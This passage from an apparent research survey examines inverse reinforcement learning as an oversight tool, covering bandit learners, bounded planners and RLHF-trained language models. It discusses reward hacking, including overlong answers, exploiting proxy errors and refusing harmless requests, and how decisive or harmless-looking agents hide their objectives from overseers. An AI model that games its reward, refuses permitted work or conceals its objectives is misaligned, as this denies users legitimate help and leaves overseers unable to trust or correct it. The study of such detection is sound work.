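Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are tight, but the sampling term is not tight for a system that has finished learning. If the system chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the standard error of the third reward after 10,000 choices is about 0.02, compared with about 0.2 if the probabilities are 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001. This hundredfold fall in κ multiplies the error by only about ten, because the frequency of a rare action also fluctuates less. The sampling term is loose because the proof uses the same allowance for chance whether an action is rare or common.

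Early exploration can cause a larger error. Suppose a system tries each of the three actions 100 times and then settles on probabilities of 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001. After 10,000 steps it has taken the second action about 197 times and the third about 110 times. The estimator treats the exploratory choices as preferences, so it puts the third action's reward only 0.59 below the second's, when the true difference is 2.30. An observer could avoid this error by dropping the first 300 steps, but would have to know when exploration ended and would have only about ten uses of the third action left to estimate from.

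### Why competence hides the rest of the objective

As β increases and the system becomes more decisive, κ falls exponentially. With rewards of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, a system with β = 1 takes the third action once in 10 steps. With β = 5, it takes the second action about 190 times in 100,000 steps and the third about 6 times. The factor 1/β lowers the bound a little, but the increase in 1/κ far outweighs this.

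A nearly deterministic system's log records the same first choice thousands of times but gives almost no evidence of how the system ranks its other options. An overseer usually wants to know that ranking, because it determines what the system does when a permission is missing, a tool fails or a new rule forbids the usual method.

A bound on the largest error also bears on the open entries in the table. If no estimated reward is off by more than e, someone who acts on the estimates loses at most 2e, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. With one state, the guarantee for the largest error therefore already makes the other two totals sublinear once every action has occurred. The conjecture is stronger, because it requires a rate that doesn't get worse as κ falls. Such a rate may be achievable for the KL divergence, which gives little weight to rare actions, but for the same reason an overseer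 would learn little about those actions from it.

As written, the conjecture can't hold for slow learners. If f(T) is proportional to T^0.9, a learner may choose at random for about T^0.9 steps (about 4,000 when T = 10,000), whatever the true rewards are. No observer can do well in that period, so the total error can't be of order √T. The conjecture needs either an assumption that the learner is faster or a term that depends on f.

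Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that a small total KL divergence would make the best-response distance small, and of the same order. Their proof gives a weaker bound, of order √(T × total KL divergence). For example, suppose two actions differ in value by 0.1, β = 1, and the observer's estimate very slightly favors the worse one. The KL divergence is then about 0.00125 per step, but acting on the estimate loses 0.1 per step. If the conjectured √T rate for total KL divergence is right, the proof bounds the best-response distance at order T^(3/4), which is still sublinear.

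### When the observer knows how the system explores

The impossibility result covers no-regret learners as a class. An observer who knows which algorithm the system uses may do much better, because the time at which the system stops choosing an action can show how bad that action is.

Guo and colleagues demonstrate this with successive elimination. This algorithm tries each remaining action in turn and drops an action when its average reward falls far enough below the highest average. After n tries of each action, the required shortfall is 2√(2 log T / n). With T = 10,000, an action dropped after 200 tries was behind by about 0.61, and one dropped after 800 was behind by about 0.30. An observer who doesn't know the constants in the rule can still tell that the first action was twice as far behind as the second.

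If a system takes an action n times on average, no method can guarantee an error below about 1/(16√n) in estimating that action's reward, even when the observer knows the system's learning algorithm. The most efficient algorithms take each bad action only about log T times in T steps. Halving the error limit for such an action therefore requires log T to quadruple, for example by going from 10,000 steps to 10¹⁶. In simulations with two actions, Guo and colleagues found that the squared error fell almost in inverse proportion to the system's regret, so the observer's estimates were more accurate for systems that lost more reward to exploration.

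In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme case, a system that follows "win-stay-lose-shift" by repeating its last action after a reward of 1 and switching after a reward of 0. It never settles on the best action, so its regret grows linearly, but an observer can tell from each choice exactly what the previous one earned.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the system currently believes about the rewards, which may differ from the true rewards. They study learners that explore according to their uncertainty. In one version, the system takes action a with probability

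Φ((μₐ − c)/σₐ),

where μₐ is its estimate of the reward, σₐ is its uncertainty about that estimate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can work out σₐ from the record if it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards. It can then invert the formula.

Suppose the system takes the first of two actions 84% of the time, and σ is 0.2 for both. Inverting the formula gives 1 for the first action and −1 for the second, so the system estimates that the first is better by 0.4. If σ were 0.02, the same 84% would imply an estimated difference of only 0.04. An observer who assumed a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer a difference of about 1.7 for either value of σ.

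One action isn't enough to estimate the probability that the system would choose it, so this method needs more data than an ordinary trajectory provides. Petriconi and colleagues let the learner update only between batches, and in their simulations each batch has 500 to 2,000 choices. With four actions and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, their 95% bound on the error in the action frequencies is about 0.06. With that bound, their theorem applies only to steps where the chosen action and the system's most frequent action both have a probability above about 0.13.

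Such steps become rare as the system settles. The main error measure averages over the whole record and treats the error on all other steps as zero, so it falls partly because fewer steps count. In the simulations, the error on the steps that counted levelled off while the overall average kept falling. The averaging estimator and this inversion therefore have the same limitation, although they make different assumptions about the learner.

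### Acting on the system instead of only watching

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer could gain by intervening. Research on repeated games suggests that ordinary interaction may not be enough. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) consider a player who faces a no-regret learner and doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Even with only two candidate payoff tables, some no-regret learner can keep the player from learning enough to exploit it under both. The player can succeed when it knows enough about the learner's update rule. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adds that an observer who watches one fixed pair of policies play each other may be unable to identify a strategically useful reward, even with unlimited data.

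*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that someone who can pay no-regret agents can learn their utility functions without knowing their algorithms. For example, payments could distinguish the coding agents with rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9). If an overseer added 0.2 to the reward for asking for help, the first agent would learn to ask for help and the second would keep repairing programs. This wouldn't work on a model with frozen weights, because the overseer has to control a reward from which the agent is still learning.

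### Several states and an assumed β

When there are several states, the averaging estimator treats each one separately and returns action values, not rewards. It assumes that the action values in each state add up to a known number, which sets aside the ambiguity from potential shaping without resolving it. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the observer would assign values of 0.05 and −0.05 to the two actions at B whether the true reward function was R or R′. To calculate rewards from action values, the observer would also need the true sum of the action values in each state and the environment's transition probabilities.

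The guarantee weights the error in each state by the square root of that state's share of the visits. A state that the system visits once in 10,000 steps has a weight of 0.01, so the total error can be small even if the estimate is useless in the one state where an agent came across a password.

The action values have no discount either. If a system can earn a reward of 1 at every step forever, their defining equation becomes Q = 1 + Q, which has no finite solution. The definition is therefore better suited to tasks that end than to continuous deployment.

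The hardest assumption for an overseer to check is the Boltzmann formula with a known β. With one state, any set of frequencies above zero fits the formula exactly for some rewards, so the estimator returns an answer even if the system doesn't choose according to the formula. An agent that picks three tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time because its training examples had those proportions gets the same estimate as one that follows the formula and values them at 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Developers know the temperature at which a language model samples its text, but temperature controls the randomness of each word or word fragment given the model's own scores, which need not be estimates of any reward.

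## Modelling limited planning, and learning the model from examples

The Boltzmann formula describes a system that evaluates every action correctly but sometimes picks a worse one. Many mistakes instead happen during planning, when an agent stops too soon and settles on a bad plan, which it then carries out correctly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes such mistakes in its behavioural model. Its observer starts with a list of possible goals, watches a single unfinished trajectory and updates the probability of each goal after every step.

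### An agent that stops searching too soon

The modelled agent plans with A\*, a search algorithm that ranks each state by the length of the path to it plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The agent chooses which state to examine next partly at random, favouring the most promising ones. The maximum number of states it examines, its search budget, is also random. The budget is the number of successes before the r-th failure in repeated trials that each succeed with probability q. Its average is rq/(1 − q), or 38 states for the settings in the main tests (r = 2 and q = 0.95). After searching, the agent follows its partial plan, and it plans again when it reaches the end or meets a state that is not in the plan.

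Under this model, a failed plan can be good evidence of a goal. In one of the test games, an agent uses keys to reach a gem, and each key works only once. Suppose the agent has one key and faces three locked doors. The first leads to a red gem, the second to a storeroom with two more keys, and the third to another locked door with a blue gem behind it. The agent uses its key on the third door and gets stuck.

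An observer who assumes exact optimality must reject both gems, because this move puts both out of reach. The Boltzmann model treats the move as a random slip whichever gem the agent wants, and does not account for the door leading towards the blue one. But the move makes sense for an agent that wanted the blue gem and stopped searching before finding the second door. If finding that door takes 30 states, about 46% of budgets are too small. Suppose every agent that wants the blue gem but has too small a budget opens the third door, while an agent that wants the red gem opens it only 2% of the time. The failed plan is then about 23 times as likely from an agent that wants the blue gem as from one that wants the red gem.

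### Keeping a sample of goals and plans

The observer can't add up the probabilities of every plan an agent might have made, so it keeps a sample of hypotheses called particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a simulated agent's plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the observer moves each particle one step along its plan and multiplies its weight by the probability of that observation under the plan, so particles whose plans lead elsewhere lose weight. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer drops the low-weight ones and copies the high-weight ones. It can also give a particle a new goal near the agent's current position, or replan from the point where the particle's path left the agent's actual path, so a dropped goal can come back.

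Inference takes little compute because the simulated agents plan only a little way ahead, and the observer calls the planner only when a particle reaches the end of its plan. Ordinary Bayesian IRL has to work out the best policy for every goal beforehand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their observer with two that assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational. One calculated its policies from states drawn at random. The other was given the test trajectories in advance, which a real online observer wouldn't have, and concentrated on the states in them. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a trajectory.

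| Domain | Possible goals | Search-budget observer | Boltzmann observer | Boltzmann observer with advance access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi (carry a passenger) | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words (spell a word) | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection (attack servers) | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the gem and intrusion tasks because its calculations had not converged. It also averaged 154 seconds per step on the gem task, compared with 0.86 for the search-budget observer. These results show that planning for every goal in advance takes too much computation, but they don't show much about which behavioural model is more accurate. The Boltzmann observer with advance access gives a better comparison. By this stage, it ranked the true goal first more often than the search-budget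 observer in all four domains, but the search-budget observer did better early on in three of them. After a quarter of the trajectory in the gem task, for example, the search-budget observer was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann observer.

The suboptimal trajectories in these tests came from the same model the observer assumed, with the same settings. In separate tests with matched settings, accuracy was 73% on the gem game and 87% on Block Words. When the agents instead had q = 0.8, which cuts the average budget to 8 states, accuracy fell to 53% and 70%, partly because short-sighted behaviour gives less evidence about the goal. On trajectories from five people, whose way of planning was unknown, accuracy was 79% and 73%.

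Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge an agent's goal at regular points in ten gem-game trajectories, six of which were suboptimal or failed. The search-budget observer's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer with advance access. In one trajectory, the agent turned back for a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. People and the search-budget observer both switched their guess to the blue gem. The Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because under its model an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps by chance.

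Agreement with eight people suggests that the model resembles the way humans interpret each other, but not that it fits a trained AI system, whose mistakes may have nothing to do with a short search. Intrusion Detection comes closest to an overseer's problem, but the observer had a formal description of the environment and a list of 20 goals that included the true one. If the true goal is missing, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the observer may become confident in a wrong one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have infinitely many possible goals, and that many goals are only steps towards others.

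### Goals, beliefs and memory

Recent work relaxes several of these restrictions. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot infers a demonstrator's intent as an open-ended Python program, rather than choosing from a fixed list of goals. The program can express subgoals and their order. The method still assumes a boundedly rational planner, with limits on both the choice of tasks and the movements that carry them out. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of behavioural model. It proposes a set of mental variables, such as goals and beliefs, infers their values from behaviour and adjusts the set as needed.

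*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together. Its modelled agent has no search budget. The agent follows the Boltzmann formula in preferring actions that lead to lower-cost plans, but it calculates the cost from the state it believes it is in. An observer using this model could explain the walk to the closed café by a mistaken belief about opening hours rather than a liking for walks.

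*More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates a limit on an agent's memory while passively watching it. Each of the observer's particles is a guess about both the size of the limit and what the agent currently remembers. This method might suit an AI agent that loses earlier text from its context window, since repeating a command could mean the agent has forgotten the result. But the observer needs a correct model of how memories fade, and the paper assumes it has one.

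If an observer knows an agent's bias, the agent's behaviour can reveal more about its rewards than a rational agent's would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a hole between an agent and two rewards. A rational agent avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which reward is larger, but only if the observer knows that the agent is optimistic.

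### Learning an unknown planner

An observer could try to learn the bias from data instead of guessing it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use a neural network as the planner. The network takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches a new record of behaviour.

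Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. Shah said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he couldn't state this assumption formally. The code implements it by using one network for every task, which favours simple planners.

The observer must also either know the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks or assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. If it knows the reward function in some tasks, it learns the planner from those tasks first. If it assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, it trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

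The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes. Six were noise-free. Of these, one was optimal, one looked only a short way ahead, two discounted the future hyperbolically, and two misjudged how often their moves would succeed. The other six were noisy versions of these. The observer had the demonstrators' complete policies in 8,000 mazes, which is far more data than one trajectory. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward this earned. The averages below for the noise-free and noisy groups are calculated from their results for individual demonstrators.

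| Observer's planner | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started near optimal, then adapted | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

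Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network was an imperfect planner. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support that conclusion for noise-free demonstrators, but the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones for noisy demonstrators. They don't report results for an exact planner adapted to noisy demonstrators, which might have done well there too.

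The scores also overstate how much the observer learned about the reward function. Shah explained on AXRP that a good score depended mainly on finding the single most rewarding square.

When Shah and colleagues used neither the near-optimal starting point nor known rewards, the inferred reward functions earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. But this version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves in altered mazes, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. An overseer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

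### Learning the map from behaviour to reward

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Will Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. They collect behaviour from many tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward function directly from the behaviour. One part of the network condenses a set of trajectories T into a list of numbers f(T). Another part, g, takes these numbers and any state s, and predicts the reward there. Training minimises the average of

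( g(s, f(T)) − R(s) )²,

where R is the true reward function for the task. The states with known rewards don't have to appear in the trajectories.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the average of R(s) over the reward functions that could have produced the trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that is optimal for this average earns the highest expected reward possible given the evidence, because expected return is linear in the reward. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit, that the network can represent the right answer, and that the training states cover the state space. It also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

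The average is useful for choosing a policy, but it can hide how likely each possible reward is, which is what an overseer most needs to know. Suppose half of the training agents that produced a certain record had a reward of +1 for deleting a failing test, and half had −1. The network would predict 0, as it would if all the agents were indifferent. Predicting the probability of each reward requires a different output from the network.

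The main experiments used a simulated robot arm in 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 states of known reward. Scores are averaged over time, where 1 means the arm or the object it carries is at the goal and 0 means it is as far away as at the start. In a deliberately difficult test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of its goal. The network learned to undo this distortion. Policies trained on its inferred rewards scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.78 for picking up and placing an object, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods, which assume that demonstrations are good attempts at the task, scored 0 or less.

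In another test, the arm only gestured towards the place where the object should go. The training data contained no examples of a gesturing arm picking anything up, but the network inferred rewards that led to a score of 0.82. It also worked with a single demonstration in which 87% of the movements were random. A trained network can therefore work with very little data from the system it observes, but training it takes a lot of data from other systems. With 80 training tasks instead of 1,280, the scores for the mirrored demonstrations fell to 0.81 and 0.50.

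Predicting the goal's position instead of a whole reward function required less data. With 80 tasks, this version scored 0.93 and 0.76. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors in the inferred reward, which a policy can exploit. An overseer with few calibration systems might likewise do better to ask one specific question, such as whether an agent values passing tests, than to infer a complete reward function.

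On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the direct method did at least as well as the learned planner for every demonstrator and came close to the maximum score. The observer again had complete policies. All the demonstrators in both sets of experiments followed scripts or planning algorithms, so neither shows how well the method would work on trained AI systems.

### Calibrating the map on AI systems

AI systems seem well suited to this method because it needs examples with known rewards, and a developer knows the reward function that trained a system. On AXRP, Shah called it unrealistic in practice to know people's reward functions for some of their tasks, although the host, Daniel Filan, argued that it can work in some experiments, such as those that pay people in lottery tickets. A developer could train many agents on different reward functions, record how each behaves in the environment where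 the real system will work, and fit a map from behaviour to reward. We know of no work that has done this and then applied the map to a separate trained system, so what follows is inference.

The main difficulty is that the objective an agent acquires may differ from its training reward. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, rewarding 500 of them for getting the coin and the other 500 for reaching the end. They then record all the agents on levels with the coin elsewhere. Suppose 90% of the coin-trained agents and all the others run past the coin to the end. Of these 950 agents, 450 are labelled "coin". Given a new agent that runs past the coin, the map will therefore assign a reward of 0.47 to the coin and 0.53 to the end, even though going to the end accounts for everything this agent does.

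The map meets the theorem's standard, because 47% is the correct probability that the developers rewarded the agent for the coin. It treats running past the coin as a distortion to undo, just as it did with circling the mirror image of the goal. That is useful for a robot trying to help someone who expresses their wishes badly. But an overseer wants to know the effective objective, and the map removes the behaviour that reveals the problem.

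Developers could instead label each agent by what it pursues in tests that separate the possible objectives, for example by putting the coin and the end of the level in opposite directions. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a way to choose such tests by looking for environments in which an agent's behaviour is likely to reveal most about hidden features of how it thinks. Labels from these tests would be closer to the effective objective, but developers would be inferring them from behaviour, using their own assumptions about how objectives lead to actions, and could only label objectives they had thought to test for.

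The map may also fail on a system unlike those used to calibrate it. A different architecture, more training or a longer context could change the mistakes an agent makes, and the theorem gives no guarantee for behaviour outside the training distribution. MERIT-IRL's prior has the same weakness because it also relies on the target resembling other agents. Developers could check part of this by fitting the map to agents from some training methods and testing it on agents from others. Success would be some evidence that the map works on similar new systems, but little evidence that it works on an agent that had learned to look harmless, unless the calibration set included such agents and the developers had recognised them.

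## Experiments that recover the objectives of trained AI systems

The most direct test of IRL on AI systems is to train a system on a known reward, show an observer only what the system does, and compare the reward the observer infers with the real one. Several studies have done this with language models. Most concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to write responses that score well. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, the language model may learn reward hacking, which means raising its score without giving better answers, for example by making them longer.

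*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct the reward behind a model's RLHF training and find the parts that encourage reward hacking. The observer can collect responses from the model before and after RLHF, but has no access to the reward model or the training logs.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its earlier version. With that penalty, the policy that does best is

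π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · exp(β R(x, y)),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and 1/β is the weight of the penalty. This is the maximum-entropy model, except that the default is the old policy instead of random choice.

Suppose the old model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20%, and the new model gives each half the time. The odds of a long answer have risen fourfold, so with β = 1 its reward must exceed the short answer's by log 4, or about 1.39. An observer who saw only the new model would conclude from the Boltzmann formula that the two rewards were equal.

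The figure of 1.39 reflects what RLHF rewarded, while the even split is the model's current behavior. The reconstructed reward therefore covers only part of the model's effective objective. For example, if a model flattered its users exactly as often after RLHF as before, flattery would have no weight in the reconstructed reward.

To estimate R, the observer takes one response from the new model and four from the old model for each prompt. It trains a neural network to score all five so that the new model's response comes out on top. The network's probability that response i came from the new model is

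exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the five responses. Beigi and colleagues prove that the sum over all possible responses, which makes maximum-entropy IRL so expensive, cancels here because it is the same for all five candidates. The data then determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking of responses, and up to scale if β is unknown.

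With enough data, the network's score approaches log(π_new/π_old) plus that constant, regardless of why the two models differ. Like the averaging estimator, the method therefore returns a reward function even when its behavioural model is wrong.

### How close the reconstruction came

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, separately on five published reward models so that they could compare each reconstructed reward with the true one. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five results. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases.

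They also retrained the old model on the reconstructed reward. In their comparison of methods, the old model scored 2.15 on the true reward, the original RLHF model 4.55 and the retrained model 4.41, so the reconstruction recovered about 94% of the improvement. Training the old model to imitate the RLHF model's responses gave only 3.78. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without building a separate reward model, did slightly better than the reconstruction, at 4.52. An overseer who only wanted to copy the model would therefore not need IRL, but IRL produces a reward that the overseer can examine.

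### Finding and removing reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues examine the reward network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Since the last step of the reward network is linear, the total reward is approximately a sum of the features' contributions. The features may describe what RLHF rewarded, but since they come from the observer's reward network, they don't show that the language model represents the same things internally.

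The observer also needs 100 to 500 examples that someone has already labelled as reward hacking. For each feature it calculates

(average contribution in hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation,

and flags the feature if its average contribution to the hacked examples is positive and this index exceeds 2. For example, a verbosity feature that usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 in hacked examples has an index of 3. A helpfulness feature that contributes 2.2 instead of its usual 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an index of only 0.4. The observer flags the verbosity feature, although helpfulness contributes more reward.

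The table shows how well the flagged features detected hacked responses. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Kind of hacking | Original reward score | Simple rule for that kind | Flagged features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting errors in a proxy reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
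| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features were clearly the best detector. The abstract's claim of more than 90% precision is harder to support, since the detailed results give a precision of 0.78 to 0.84 averaged over all thresholds. For overlong answers, the observer flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. The observer already had labels showing which responses were hacked, although Beigi and colleagues describe this as discovery without being told what to look for. They acknowledge that needing labelled examples limits the method's use against unexpected kinds of hacking.

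They then retrained the model in four ways. The first removes the flagged features from the reward, the second penalizes them, and the third caps their contribution. The fourth, which needs the least compute, samples 16 responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. In the table, "Proxy minus true reward" measures how much the model exploits errors in the proxy, and the last column compares answers of equal length.

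| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Wins on answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 50.0% |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the old model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 56.2% |
| InfoRM, a more robust reward model | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | not reported |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 63.5% |
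| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 71.8% |

Penalising the flagged features didn't make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. It refused 91.2% of them, compared with 89.8% after the original RLHF. The reduction in hacking is better evidence about the features than the detection scores are, because training against features that merely accompanied the hacking would probably have reduced it less. However, the comparison gives IR³ an advantage, because the general-purpose baselines in the table didn't use the labelled examples of hacking.

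### An earlier attempt with toxicity

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues had already used IRL to audit language models on a smaller scale in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. Their observer fits a linear reward to the old model's internal representation of a sentence. The reward is intended to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones by a set margin, and the loss gives more weight to pairs ranked in the wrong order.

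In the main results, the recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. A more detailed error analysis, on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic test sentences, gives lower figures. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 74.6%. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74% of the non-toxic sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 84.6%. Greater size improved overall accuracy, but the most common error changed from missing toxic sentences to labelling non-toxic ones as toxic.

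An auditor wants to know what the training rewarded, including its mistakes, so the right measure is agreement with the true reward used in training, not accuracy on toxicity labels. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward's classification in only 72% of cases. In 14.6% of cases, it correctly classified a sentence that the true reward misclassified, which would be welcome in a toxicity filter but makes it a less accurate record of what the training rewarded.

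It's also unclear how much the observer learned from the models' behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues took the 1,500 training sentences from a labelled dataset and describe the setup as learning from "perfect demonstrations". The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences well, even though RLHF had lowered the larger model's probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%, a change from which an observer would learn little. Much of that separation may have come from the dataset's labels.

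When RLHF had failed to change a model's behaviour, IRL also failed to recover a reward that separated toxic from non-toxic text. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, and the one recovered from the larger model identified only 18% of the toxic sentences. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to diagnose poor RLHF. This is reasonable when the auditor already knows what the training was for. Otherwise, the same failure could equally mean that the training had some other aim.

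The experiment also shows reward ambiguity in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, but some gave large rewards to harmless text while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Because all eight came from the same fitting process and data, this variety is better evidence of what the data leave undetermined about the reward than of how people differ. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see the variety as a strength, because it may reflect differences in human preferences.

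### A probability distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure this ambiguity instead of picking one reward. Several of them had worked on the earlier study. They give the observer a bell-shaped probability distribution for each reward weight, with a mean for the best estimate and a standard deviation for the uncertainty. For each prompt, the observer compares a completion from the RLHF model with one from the old model. If Δ lists the differences between their features, the assumed probability that the RLHF model's completion is the better one is

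p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δ)),

where θ contains the reward weights and α is a fixed sensitivity. The observer divides the pairs into five batches and updates the distribution after each, so it needs to keep only a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. This part of the method could run online.

Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and say that a widening would point to conflicting data or a wrong model. But their own update rule never widens it. At the best fit, each weight satisfies

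1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + Σ α²Δ² · average of p(1 − p),

and every term in the sum is zero or positive. Suppose there is one feature, α and the size of Δ are both 1, and the standard deviation starts at 1. A hundred pairs that all point the same way reduce it to about 0.5. A hundred pairs that contradict each other, with half pointing each way, reduce it to about 0.2. The observer is then confident that the feature doesn't matter on average, even if the model really likes it in some contexts and dislikes it in others. An overseer can't use narrowing to check whether the behavioural model is right.

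The reported narrowing is also smaller than it seems. Bou and colleagues measure it by the sum of the log variances, which for Llama-3.2-1B was −196 for a single round and −897 after five rounds. Spread over the model's 2,048 features, that difference means the average standard deviation was only about 16% lower after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs of completions was 76% for one round and 75% for five.

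Training a model on the inferred reward was a more useful test. A model trained on the estimate from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by writing incoherent fragments. Models trained on later estimates wrote fluently and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. The extra data evidently improved the inferred reward in ways that pairwise accuracy didn't reflect.

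An overseer can also use the distribution to detect unfamiliar completions. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected completions with a probability of 0.86 to 0.88, measured as in the detection table above, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a completion's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is automatic, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted squared distance from the average training example. The variance shows where the observer has little data, but it doesn't show where the observer's assumptions are wrong.

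### An agent that takes several steps

These studies treat each response as a single choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an overseer's problem by studying an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, and it moves through a 9-by-9 grid where it must collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. At each step the model is shown the grid and told whether it holds the key, writes out its reasoning, and moves in one of four directions. It has no memory of earlier steps.

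The observer assumes that the agent chooses moves according to the Boltzmann formula, which makes moves to higher-valued cells more likely. It estimates these values as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, so it needs access to those activations as well as the log of actions. The fitted values correctly predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves from states not used in the fit, compared with 25% for uniform guessing.

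In a separate test with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's moves with optimal ones, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a better ranking of moves than the agent's behaviour shows. Part of the difference may simply be because the agent sampled its moves partly at random, so no observer could have predicted them all.

Even a perfect fit would give the value of each cell, not its reward. Some of the agent's mistakes are also hard to explain by any goal. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who assumes that the agent acts on what it knows and prefers would have to infer that it wanted to stay where it was.

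### Detecting agents without labelled actions

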